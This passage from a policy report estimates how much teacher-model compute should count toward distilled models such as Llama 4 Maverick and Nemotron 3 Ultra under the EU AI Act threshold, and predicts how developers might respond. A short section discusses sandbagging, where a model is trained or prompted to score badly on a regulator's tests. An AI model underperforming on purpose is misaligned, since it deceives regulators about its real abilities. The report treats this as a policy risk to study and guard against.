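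Behemoth's total is less certain. Meta reports a data mixture of more than 30 trillion tokens. Training Behemoth on all of it once would take at least 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Meta also reports using 32,000 chips, each performing 390 trillion operations per second. At that rate, they would reach this total in about 48 days, but Meta doesn't give the length of the run.

Meta used the forward passes from Behemoth's training to produce soft labels for most of Maverick's training data. It ran Behemoth again only for data that was new to Maverick.

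A generation-only rule is ambiguous when the same operation both trains the teacher and produces targets for the student. Running Behemoth over all 22 trillion of Maverick's tokens takes 1.27 × 10^25 FLOP. If all of that counts toward Maverick, its total is 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. If the passes shared with Behemoth's own training count toward Behemoth, Maverick's total includes only the extra passes, which covered less than half of its data. The total is then between 2.2 × 10^24 and 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP, below the European threshold of 10^25.

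The European guidelines can support either answer, depending on whether the shared passes are classed as parent training or data generation. Meta could reasonably argue that they are parent training, because Behemoth would have needed them anyway. But a developer that finished training its teacher and then ran it over the same text would have to count every pass, even if its student turned out the same.

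Erben and colleagues' distinction between frozen teachers and models that learn from each other doesn't settle the matter either, because Behemoth wasn't frozen and, as far as Meta describes, didn't learn from Maverick. Treating the two as mutually dependent would raise Maverick's total to 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

Full inheritance should also leave out the compute Behemoth used after producing each label, as with R1's checkpoint. If Behemoth's full run takes C FLOP and the labels are spread evenly over it, the average compute used before producing a label is C/2, or 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Maverick's total would then be 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP instead of 5.4 × 10^25. Both figures are well above the European threshold.

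It isn't clear how many students Behemoth had. Meta describes codistillation only for Maverick but credits Behemoth with improving both released models, Maverick and the smaller Scout. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), a separate set of technical notes, calls Behemoth the teacher of both. *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts* lists the distillation details as undisclosed.

Behemoth may never have had any users. *llama 4*, a page on a personal website, reports that Meta abandoned it before release because it performed poorly. If so, its only use was to train its students, which makes a proportional share easier to calculate than usual. Maverick would be assigned all of Behemoth's training compute if it was the only student, or about 35 percent if Scout also learned from soft labels on all 40 trillion of its own training tokens. Maverick's total would then be between 2.1 × 10^25 and 5.4 × 10^25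 FLOP. A rule that leaves the compute with the teacher would assign most of the project's compute to an unreleased model.

### Teachers made from their own student

NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a model with 55 billion active parameters. Pre-training it on 20 trillion tokens takes 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP. NVIDIA then trained it on example answers. The published number and length of the training sequences imply about 70 billion tokens, or 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP, for this stage. Reinforcement learning and distillation followed.

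For the distillation, NVIDIA made more than ten specialist teachers from versions of Ultra, in areas such as software engineering, web search and science. The student wrote answers in every area, and the relevant teacher graded each token. NVIDIA then made further teachers from the improved student and repeated the process, reusing the first round's teachers. In areas without a specialist, an earlier version of the student did the grading.

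The teacher has the same architecture as its student, so writing a token and grading it each take about 1.1 × 10^11 FLOP. Training on the token takes 3.3 × 10^11 FLOP, so grading accounts for a fifth of the round's compute. Each batch contained 1,024 answers of at most 192,000 tokens. Even a thousand batches of maximum-length answers would add 2 × 10^22 FLOP of grading, about 0.3 percent of the pre-training compute.

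Inheritance is harder because every specialist's total already includes the compute used to pre-train Ultra. The specialist for science and general reasoning trained on another 40 billion tokens, which took 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. If ten specialists each took that much, counting the shared base once would give Ultra a total of about 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Adding each teacher's full total instead would give 7.3 × 10^25. If a second round used ten new teachers, each carrying that larger total, the figure would reach 8 × 10^26. The total would grow elevenfold every round, although almost all of the added compute is the same pre-training run counted again.

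A regulator can prevent double counting by counting each training run once, even if it contributed to the student in several ways. When an earlier version of the student grades a later one, it then adds only the compute for its forward passes. But the regulator has to trace training runs rather than named models, and know which checkpoint each teacher started from.

Counting each run only once doesn't help with the outside models. At least a dozen, from OpenAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba, MiniMax and the developer of GLM, generated training data for Ultra or its teachers. One of them, the Qwen3 flagship, rewrote and labelled legal documents and added reasoning to questions about moral scenarios. Adding its 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP alone would bring Ultra's total to 1.1 × 10^25, above the European threshold. In a test on a smaller Nemotron model, NVIDIA's legal datasets produced a real but narrow gain, raising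 the average score on legal tasks from 64.6 to 74.7.

Some outside help reaches Ultra only through its teachers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote most of the reasoning data for the science specialist, which then graded Ultra's answers. A generation-only rule that goes back only one step would count the specialist's grading but not DeepSeek's writing. NVIDIA reports keeping 285,516 written-out mathematics solutions from this work but not how many it generated, so the compute spent on discarded solutions is unknown.

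The pre-training data contains synthetic text too. NVIDIA's largest category combines filtered web pages with synthetic versions of them. It makes up 49 percent of the first 15 trillion tokens and 38 percent of the remaining 5 trillion, or about 9.3 trillion tokens in total. If models with 30 billion active parameters had generated all of it and NVIDIA had discarded nothing, generation would add 5.6 × 10^23 FLOP, or 8 percent of Ultra's own training compute. Ultra's total would reach 10^25 FLOP only if the generating model had more than 180 billion active parameters or NVIDIA had discarded most of a smaller model's output. The European guidelines exclude the compute used to generate any of this text that NVIDIA published.

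NVIDIA also measured how much of each teacher's advantage the student gained, by dividing the student's improvement from distillation by the initial gap between student and teacher. The result was 17 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, 88 percent on a software-engineering test, and 173 percent on a test of computer terminal use, where the student overtook its teacher. These figures are a poor choice for the share σ in a proportional rule, because a regulator couldn't assign the student 173 percent of a teacher's training compute, and an average over the tests would depend on which ones NVIDIA chose.

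### Totals under each rule

The table gives estimated FLOP totals for one model from each pipeline. A ≥ sign marks a lower limit where the developer hasn't published enough to calculate the rest. "Own training" includes the compute used to produce any weights the model started from.

| Rule | Tülu 3 405B | Qwen3-8B | Llama 4 Maverick | Nemotron 3 Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own training only | 4 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.2 × 10^24 | ≥ 6.6 × 10^24 |
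| Own training and generation | 4 × 10^25 | ≥ 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.2 × 10^24 to 1.5 × 10^25 | ≥ 6.6 × 10^24 |
| European guidelines | 4 × 10^25 | ≥ 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.2 × 10^24 to 1.5 × 10^25 | ≥ 6.6 × 10^24 |
| Proportional share, by the teacher's total use | ≥ 4 × 10^25 | ≥ 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.1 × 10^25 to 5.4 × 10^25, if Behemoth had no other use | ≥ 6.6 × 10^24 |
| Equal division among students | ≥ 4 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24, if both large siblings taught only the six smaller models and Qwen2.5 is left out | 2.8 × 10^25, if Scout was the only other student | ≥ 6.8 × 10^24 |
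| Full inheritance | ≥ 6 × 10^25 | ≥ 6.5 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^25 to 5.4 × 10^25 | ≥ 1.1 × 10^25 |
| Capability-equivalent | Unknown | 1.5 × 10^24 before distillation, then unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

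## How each rule would change training pipelines and the market

An attribution rule gives a developer a reason to change its training pipeline only if the change would alter the model's legal status. Of the four published models, Tülu 3 405B exceeds the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP under every accounting rule, so AllenAI could not change its status by choosing different teachers. Each of the other three is above the threshold under some rules and below it under others.

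*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes useful thresholds as compromises between what regulators care about and what they can measure. A threshold works poorly when a developer can lower the measured quantity without lowering the risk. Erben and colleagues warn that every definition of cumulative compute creates incentives for designs that comply technically but defeat its purpose. They also expect "selective pressure" toward techniques that use little compute, which could discourage research on compute-intensive methods that might prove useful later. Their example is merging trained models, which adds more compute than ability. These are predictions rather than observations of what developers have done.

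### Full inheritance and the price of giving up a teacher

Full inheritance would discourage developers from distilling large teachers, but how strongly depends on what they would lose by giving up distillation. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest that distillation could cut training compute tenfold at best. In that case, training an equally capable model without a teacher would take 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is still below the European threshold.

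The table prices both options at Heim and Koessler's rate of about $7 million per 10^25 FLOP. It assumes a start-up pays $2 per million tokens for the teacher's text, while the teacher's owner pays only for the compute.

| | Owner of the teacher | Start-up that buys the text |
|---|---|---|
| Training the student | $0.34 million | $0.34 million |
| 1 trillion tokens of teacher text | $0.56 million | $2 million |
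| Total with a teacher | $0.9 million | $2.3 million |
| Equal model trained without a teacher | $3.4 million | $3.4 million |
| Saving from distillation | $2.5 million | $1 million |

If distillation cut the compute only fivefold, the owner would still save about $0.8 million, but the start-up would do better without a teacher.

The legal duties would also add more cost for the start-up than for the large laboratory. A company whose teacher exceeds the threshold already has systemic-risk duties, so one more covered model adds relatively little cost. The start-up would have to hire staff and set up procedures for a single small student. Full inheritance would therefore probably discourage the start-up from using distillation without changing the large laboratory's pipeline.

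A draft of the EU's Code of Practice would have widened this gap. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, describes the draft's provision on "safely derived models". It would have exempted providers from repeating the safety measures for a distilled or fine-tuned model if the model was no more capable than an original that had already gone through the process, and if the provider knew enough about the original's design and risks. The draft assumed that providers had this knowledge of open models and of their own models, but a start-up distilling a competitor's closed model might not have qualified.

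Sen, Wu and Ziani (2026), in *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?*, give a formal account of the competition between a teacher's owner and a company that distils from it. The newcomer buys n tokens at the owner's market price and gets a model of quality

q = q_max − k / n^t

k measures how efficiently the newcomer learns, and t is between zero and one, so each extra token helps less than the one before. The newcomer's maximum quality, q_max, is always below the teacher's. Users then choose between the two models by quality and price. Distillation can leave users better off than if the newcomer got its data elsewhere, because the second model is better. A large enough penalty stops distillation, but the teacher's owner can then charge monopoly prices.

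In Sen and colleagues' model, which doesn't cover attribution rules, a company can reduce its expected penalty by distilling less, because the chance of detection rises with the number of tokens. Under full inheritance, the teacher's whole training run would count from the first token, so a start-up that had accepted the duties would have no regulatory reason to limit how much it distills.

The teacher's owner would sell fewer tokens but face less competition. It could also compete with the newcomer by releasing a smaller model distilled from its own, a strategy Sen and colleagues call self-distillation. Full inheritance would make this easier, since the owner already has the compliance staff and its rivals don't.

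A small open-weight student that inherited 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP would also lose an exemption under the AI Act. According to the AI Office's draft, providers of open-source models don't have to draw up the usual technical documentation unless the model poses systemic risk. Academic groups could still experiment, because the Act excludes models used only for research before they reach the market. They would face difficulties once they released a general-purpose student for others to use.

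### Generation-only counting and the supply of data

Developers pay for the teacher's forward passes, so they already try to use fewer of them. Counting generation compute mostly reinforces that motive. In the earlier example of 100 billion tokens of correct solutions, choosing the stronger teacher saves about $170,000 in computing whether or not a regulator counts the operations.

The rule could change the choice of a developer who prefers soft labels for technical reasons. Soft labels for all 10 trillion of the example student's tokens take ten times as much compute as the generated text. If soft labels would put the student just above the threshold, the developer might switch to text and accept a somewhat weaker student. A regulator might not mind this, but the developer would be choosing a training method for legal reasons.

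The test that Erben and colleagues propose would strengthen this pressure. Because it counts soft labels but not reusable text, a developer could remove all the teacher's compute from the total by switching from soft labels to text. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that a careless definition could influence how companies organize their pipelines, and their own proposal could do the same.

A generation-only rule treats self-made and bought data alike only if suppliers pass on their figures. A buyer that has to guess how much text its supplier discarded will tend to report less than a developer with complete logs, and in the running example could report less than half as much. If regulators accept such guesses, suppliers have no reason to record what they discard, and buyers near the threshold have an incentive not to ask for those records.

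A cautious default could reverse this. Suppose a buyer without records had to assume that the supplier discarded nine tokens in ten. A vendor that had discarded only half could show this and cut the example student's total from 1.28 × 10^24 to 6.4 × 10^23 FLOP, so good records would help it sell data. But a small vendor using somebody else's closed model can't document the teacher's size, so it would lose customers to laboratories that sell data from their own models and can document their size.

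The lobby-register submission asks the Commission to stop tracking generation compute altogether. It argues that a synthetic dataset rarely enters the final training mixture whole, and that nobody can isolate the compute behind the part that does. The first argument is weak against a rule that deliberately counts discarded samples. The second is stronger when one dataset is used to train several models, because the guidelines don't explain how to divide the compute among them. The final guidelines kept the tracking requirement for private data, and it is unknown whether any developer has changed suppliers as a result.

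### Publishing data to lower the total

The European exemption for public synthetic data gives developers a reason to publish theirs, though usually a weak one. Publishing the example dataset would remove 8 × 10^23 FLOP from its developer's total, but it would also give competitors text that cost about $560,000 in computing to generate. Publication could change the model's status only if its total was between 10^25 and 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP beforehand.

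Developers released synthetic datasets such as UltraFeedback (2023) before the exemption existed, so a new release isn't evidence that the exemption works.

*A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) analyses a similar incentive, the legal exemptions for open-source models. In the paper, the creator of a general model decides how openly to release it, knowing that another company may fine-tune it. The model's initial performance determines whether a larger penalty or a stricter definition of openness changes that decision more.

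A developer would probably also be more willing to publish trillions of tokens of rewritten web pages than a small set of solutions that gives its model an advantage. Publishing the web pages would also lower the total more, because generating them takes far more compute. Under the exemption, developers would therefore tend to publish bulk text and keep the most useful teaching data private.

Start-ups and academic groups would benefit from the free text, and vendors of similar text would lose business to it. But some developers couldn't easily use the exemption. Sen and colleagues report that all major language-model companies regard training a competing model on their outputs as a breach of their terms. A start-up that published a dataset written by one of these companies' models could draw attention to such a breach.

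### Popular teachers and large families

Dividing a teacher's training compute by usage favours students whose teacher has many other users. If use of the example teacher's chatbot grew from 10 trillion tokens to 100 trillion, the student's share of that compute would fall from 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP to 3.3 × 10^23. If a start-up built a specialist teacher for one student, all of the teacher's training compute would count towards that student. The rule would therefore encourage start-ups to rely on the companies with the most popular chatbots.

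Equal division would have a similar effect on data vendors. The vendor with the most customers could offer each of them the smallest share, which would attract customers near the threshold and reduce the shares further. A new vendor with one or two customers couldn't offer shares that small, even if it had better data.

Equal division also rewards a developer for making more students. At the price used above, the university group's medical classifier takes about 40 cents of computing to train. If it counted as a student, training it could change the legal status of models that cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. A regulator could count only released general-purpose models, but it still couldn't tell from their number whether a developer had made them to avoid the threshold. Alibaba, for example, trained six smaller Qwen3 models with help from two larger ones, and a family like that makes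 commercial sense even without a threshold.

No compute threshold discussed here uses either kind of division, so these effects are all predictions.

### Would a company want its model to look weak?

Capability-equivalent compute gives a developer near a threshold a reason to want its model to score badly. Erben and colleagues note that developers can train or prompt a model to underperform on benchmarks, a practice called sandbagging. The model a regulator tests may also differ from the one customers use.

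FIZ Karlsruhe, a German institute for scientific information, disagrees that developers would have an incentive to lower their scores. Its *Statement of the Consultation for the Commission Guidelines* (2025) argues that they would hardly want to, because the model would then look less powerful than its rivals. Developers do advertise benchmark results when they release a model, which supports this part of the argument.

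This argument is convincing for tests that customers follow. It doesn't apply to text-prediction loss, which few customers compare, or to private tests of a model's ability to help with cyberattacks. A company could do well on the public tests and badly on the regulator's, and a large gap between the two sets of results would be a reason to investigate.

FIZ Karlsruhe is much less confident about compute. It predicts that providers "could and probably will" optimize models to fall below the limit, and names distillation as a way to improve a model without adding to its own compute. It also asks, in its answer to the consultation, whether the training of Meta's Behemoth should count toward the smaller models. But it gives no example of a developer that chose distillation to stay below a threshold.

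### What firms do near other thresholds

Better evidence comes from laws that depend on company size. As French companies grow, they have to set up a works council, share profits with employees and have an auditor certify their accounts (IPP, 2022). Many labour laws start to apply at 50 employees. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2012) estimated the burden from data on French firms from 1995 to 2007. In a revised version, they put it at the equivalent of a 2.3 percent variable tax on labour.

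A 2013 version of the study found that workers lost the most, large firms lost less, and small firms gained the most. A threshold can therefore help the firms it exempts, and those firms may oppose changing it.

Many French employers that appeared to keep their firms below a regulatory size threshold had instead misreported their size. *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds* finds a peak at 49 employees in the sizes that employers declare in tax documents. The peak disappears when researchers reconstruct firm size from the social security records of individual workers.

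Providers also declare their own compute totals, and the Commission accepts an error of up to 30 percent. If many providers reported totals just below 10^25 FLOP, some might have trained smaller models, some might have changed teachers, and others might have chosen a favourable estimate. Regulators would need an independent record to distinguish these cases. Erben and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could supply one, because they already record customers' computing for billing.

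*The Costs of Firm Growth* uses the clustering of firms below a threshold to estimate the total burden the rules place on them, including non-monetary burdens. The same method might one day be used to estimate how much developers dislike systemic-risk duties, but there are currently too few models, and public compute estimates are too rough. Even Epoch AI's "confident" estimates can be off by a factor of three, so a model that took 9 × 10^24 FLOP could appear anywhere from 3 × 10^24 to 2.7 × 10^25.

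Clearer rules may lead more firms to cluster just inside the legal limit. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (He, 2026) simulated markets of 80 firms that learned by trial and error and copied profitable rivals. Under a vague rule, 37 percent of firms operated just inside the limit. Under a clear, machine-readable rule, 41 percent did, and the simulation's index of consumer harm rose from 0.175 to 0.202. The simulation used assumed costs and benefits, not estimates from real firms, so it shows only that this effect is possible. If the effect is real, the EU's detailed list of exclusions would lead more developers to stay just inside the limit than a vaguer rule would, but it would also give honest developers more certainty.

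### Are the duties expensive enough to matter?

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that compliance would add only a small fraction to the cost of developing a frontier model. That is plausible for a teacher, but much less so for a small student that exceeds the threshold only because its teacher's compute is counted.

Published estimates of compliance costs don't fit this question well. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites estimates that complying with the AI Act could account for up to 17 percent of the cost of an AI system, or up to €400,000 for some types, but these cover finished applications, not general-purpose models with systemic risk. A cost of €400,000 would be about 2 percent of the $25 million it would cost to train the example teacher, but more than the $340,000 cost of training the student.

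Even so, it is less than the $1 million that the start-up saves by distilling in the best case, so duties at that price wouldn't change its pipeline. Systemic-risk duties might cost more. AEI's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US* shows how economists estimate such costs, using California's privacy risk assessments as an example. They multiplied 120 hours of work by a blended wage of $56.40, which gives about $6,800 per firm. At that wage, $1 million would pay for nearly 18,000 hours, or about nine people for a year. But specialists in model testing and security earn much more, and the duties last as long as the model is on the market. The start-up could plausibly choose to distill or not. A large laboratory, which saves $2.5 million and already employs the specialists, would almost certainly keep distilling.

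Uncertainty about the rule could deter a start-up more than the duties themselves would. The AI Office's draft lists fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. €15 million is more than six times the cost of the start-up's distilled student. A cautious company might avoid a teacher whose compute it can't estimate, even if the student would probably be exempt.

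However, developers have a strong commercial incentive to distill. Sen and colleagues report that Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models on an industrial scale. If the accusations are correct, these companies thought the outputs were worth a serious dispute, and an extra compliance cost might not have stopped them. They would also have had good reason not to name their teacher in a compute report. Full inheritance would then mainly burden developers that buy their data openly.

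### Remedies and their side effects

One way to stop companies from moving compute between legal entities is to count related companies together. Dean Ball, who co-wrote the case for regulating companies instead of models, includes such a clause in a draft American statute. One of its tests is an average of 25 million monthly users, counted across "substantially similar offerings" and affiliates under common control. A similar clause for compute would treat text from a subsidiary as if the developer had generated it, but it wouldn't cover independent vendors. Extending the clause to every business partner would cover them, but could also treat a start-up as part of a large laboratory because of one investment or supply contract.

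Minimum amounts keep developers from crossing a threshold because of a trivial addition of compute. Under the AI Office's draft, a company that modified another company's model would have become the provider of a systemic-risk model if the original was just below 10^25 FLOP and the modification pushed the total over. The lobby-register submission warned of "perverse incentives", since a company might skip a small safety improvement to stay below the threshold. Any attribution rule has this problem when a student's total is just below the threshold. Ignoring small additions solves it, but it gives developers a second limit to stay under, and repeated small additions can add up to a large one.

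FIZ Karlsruhe suggests replacing the single compute threshold with two. Models below the lower threshold would be exempt, models above the upper one would be covered, and a regulator would weigh several criteria for those in between. FIZ Karlsruhe proposed this for defining general-purpose models, but it would also suit distillation, because the regulator could consider the teacher without converting its influence into FLOP. A small change in compute would matter less, but more developers would begin training without knowing which duties apply.

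Raising the threshold would also leave many students well below it. Erben and colleagues and the lobby-register submission both recommend 10^26 FLOP for the EU, which would exempt the example student even under full inheritance. Linking the threshold to the largest known training runs would keep it current, but Erben and colleagues warn that leading laboratories might then time or shape their disclosures to influence it.

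An anti-avoidance clause, like those in tax law, would let a regulator disregard an arrangement whose main purpose was to lower the compute total. It would work best against arrangements with no technical use, such as student models that nobody ever runs. It would be hard to apply to the choice between text and soft labels, because a developer can nearly always cite cost or storage as the reason. Broad clauses also make planning harder. Erben and colleagues describe a provider that relies on a technique outside the current definition and has to reconsider its release when the definition changes during training. A clause that depended on the regulator's view of the provider's motives could force the same reconsideration without any change in the law.

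Capability-based designation avoids the question of motive. In He's simulation, the most effective remedy was an outcome check, which triggered intervention when a firm's conduct appeared harmful. Combined with random variation in audits, it reduced the harm index from 0.202 to 0.177 without raising the expected number of audits. In a smaller set of runs, removing the outcome check raised harm from 0.177 to 0.197, while removing the random variation raised it only to 0.179. Firms still used strategies near or beyond the limit 80 percent of the time, down from 87 percent.

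The lobby-register submission proposes a capability test as an optional alternative to the compute threshold. Providers would choose the test for models with high compute and modest abilities, but not for distilled students with low compute and strong abilities. The test would reach those students only if a regulator could start the process itself, as the Commission can under Article 51.

The submission would also relax the comparison between a derived model and its original. The draft Code required the derived model to score no higher than the original on any leading test of general capability. The submission would require this only for a majority of the relevant categories, of which it lists six, including software engineering and autonomous tool use. A student could therefore outscore its teacher in both of those and still count as safely derived, provided it met the other conditions.
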